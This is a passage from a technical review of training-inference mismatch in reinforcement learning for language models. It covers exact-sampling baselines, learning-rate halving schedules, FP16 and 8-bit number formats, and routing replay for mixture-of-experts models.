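Using the recorded probabilities gives the right ratio, but the training program still computes the gradient with its own version of the policy. The study suggests that some updates therefore improve the training program's version without improving what the sampler writes. In a test on school mathematics, the probabilities of 17.3 per cent of tokens moved in the opposite direction from their advantages, compared with none when using VeXact. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) argues that training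 should improve the policy that the inference program runs, because that is the one users get.

Existing corrections could come close to the exact version. The best combination truncated each token's mismatch ratio and rejected responses whose total mismatch was too large. Rejecting responses based on the mismatch ratio worked better than using the full ratio, which also includes the change in the policy. VeXact samples somewhat more slowly, so the study presents it mainly as a reference for testing such corrections.

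#### Lowering the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues changed the learning rate rather than correcting the mismatch directly. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, the gradient norm in their Qwen3-4B run rose before the run collapsed at around step 300. Lowering the rate to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small. They conclude that the mismatch depends on the weights that training reaches, and is not a fixed amount of rounding noise.

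They argue for smaller steps because the expected progress from an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, while the damage from gradient noise is proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving the rate halves the progress but cuts the damage to a quarter. A low rate from the start would waste time, so they lower it only after a warning sign.

They use response length as a warning sign; it jumped from about 1,000 to more than 3,000 tokens around step 100. They prove an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. *Trust Region Masking* points out that bounds of this kind are too loose to guarantee anything for long responses. The bound makes length a plausible warning sign, but it cannot be used to predict when a run will collapse.

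The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until the rate reaches a tenth of its starting value. The best interval was about 1.8 times the step at which the length jumped, or 204 steps for the 4-billion-parameter model and 160 for an 8-billion-parameter one. With an interval of 250 steps, the smaller model still collapsed. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models in the same family, so it may not apply elsewhere.

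Repeated training on the same problems does not seem to explain the collapse. With a quarter of the data, each problem came up four times as often, but the run did not collapse any sooner. The schedule also prevented collapse when combined with token masking, which had not prevented it alone. Token truncation prevented collapse without the schedule, and adding the schedule improved accuracy further.

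These results are consistent with the VeXact experiments. Mismatch may be the source of the bias, while the learning rate determines how quickly it builds up. A rising gradient norm could then be both a result of the mismatch and a cause of further damage. Zhang and colleagues had no run with zero mismatch, so they cannot show that noise alone would have caused the collapse. Testing both sampling programs at both learning rates would separate the two effects. The Optimal Token Baseline runs suggest that reducing the noise in other ways can also help.

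#### Changing the number format

Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but coarse rounding. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses three more for precision, so its rounding errors are about an eighth as large. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposed using FP16 instead. According to Qiu and colleagues' summary, BF16 errors accumulate as the sampler generates tokens, and using FP16 for both sampling and training greatly reduces the difference between them.

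Later tests found a smaller benefit from FP16. When Zhang and colleagues switched to it, their run collapsed much as before, and the learning-rate schedule again stabilized it. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, FP16 raised average accuracy by at most 0.3 points over BF16 with no correction. Higher precision reduces rounding errors, but it does not make the sampling and training programs perform the same calculations in the same order.

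Using the same format in both programs may matter more than using a precise one. Qiu and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model in three ways, always with truncation at 2. With 16-bit training and an 8-bit sampler, the mismatch grew until the run crashed at around step 700. With 8 bits in both programs, the mismatch stayed moderate and accuracy closely followed that of the run with 16 bits in both. The 8-bit training used the wider-range format for gradients, which avoided the overflow described at the start of this section.

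#### Fixing the routing

For mixture-of-experts models, developers can also reduce the mismatch by running the router at higher precision. Qiu and colleagues found that an 8-bit router caused the most mismatch. Keeping only the router in 16 bits brought the mismatch close to that of a fully 16-bit sampler, and using 32 bits helped little more.

A more direct method records which experts the sampler used and makes the training program use the same ones. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) calls this Rollout Routing Replay. An earlier version recorded the training program's own choices when it recalculated the old probabilities. That version keeps routing constant across updates on the same batch, so it has no effect when there is only one update per batch, and it does not correct routing differences between the sampler and the training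 program.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that optimising individual tokens approximates optimising the whole response only while the sampling and training policies are close, and that a change in expert routing can push them far apart in a single step. Routing replay prevents these changes but leaves the smaller rounding differences within each expert, so a system may still need to correct the token ratios.
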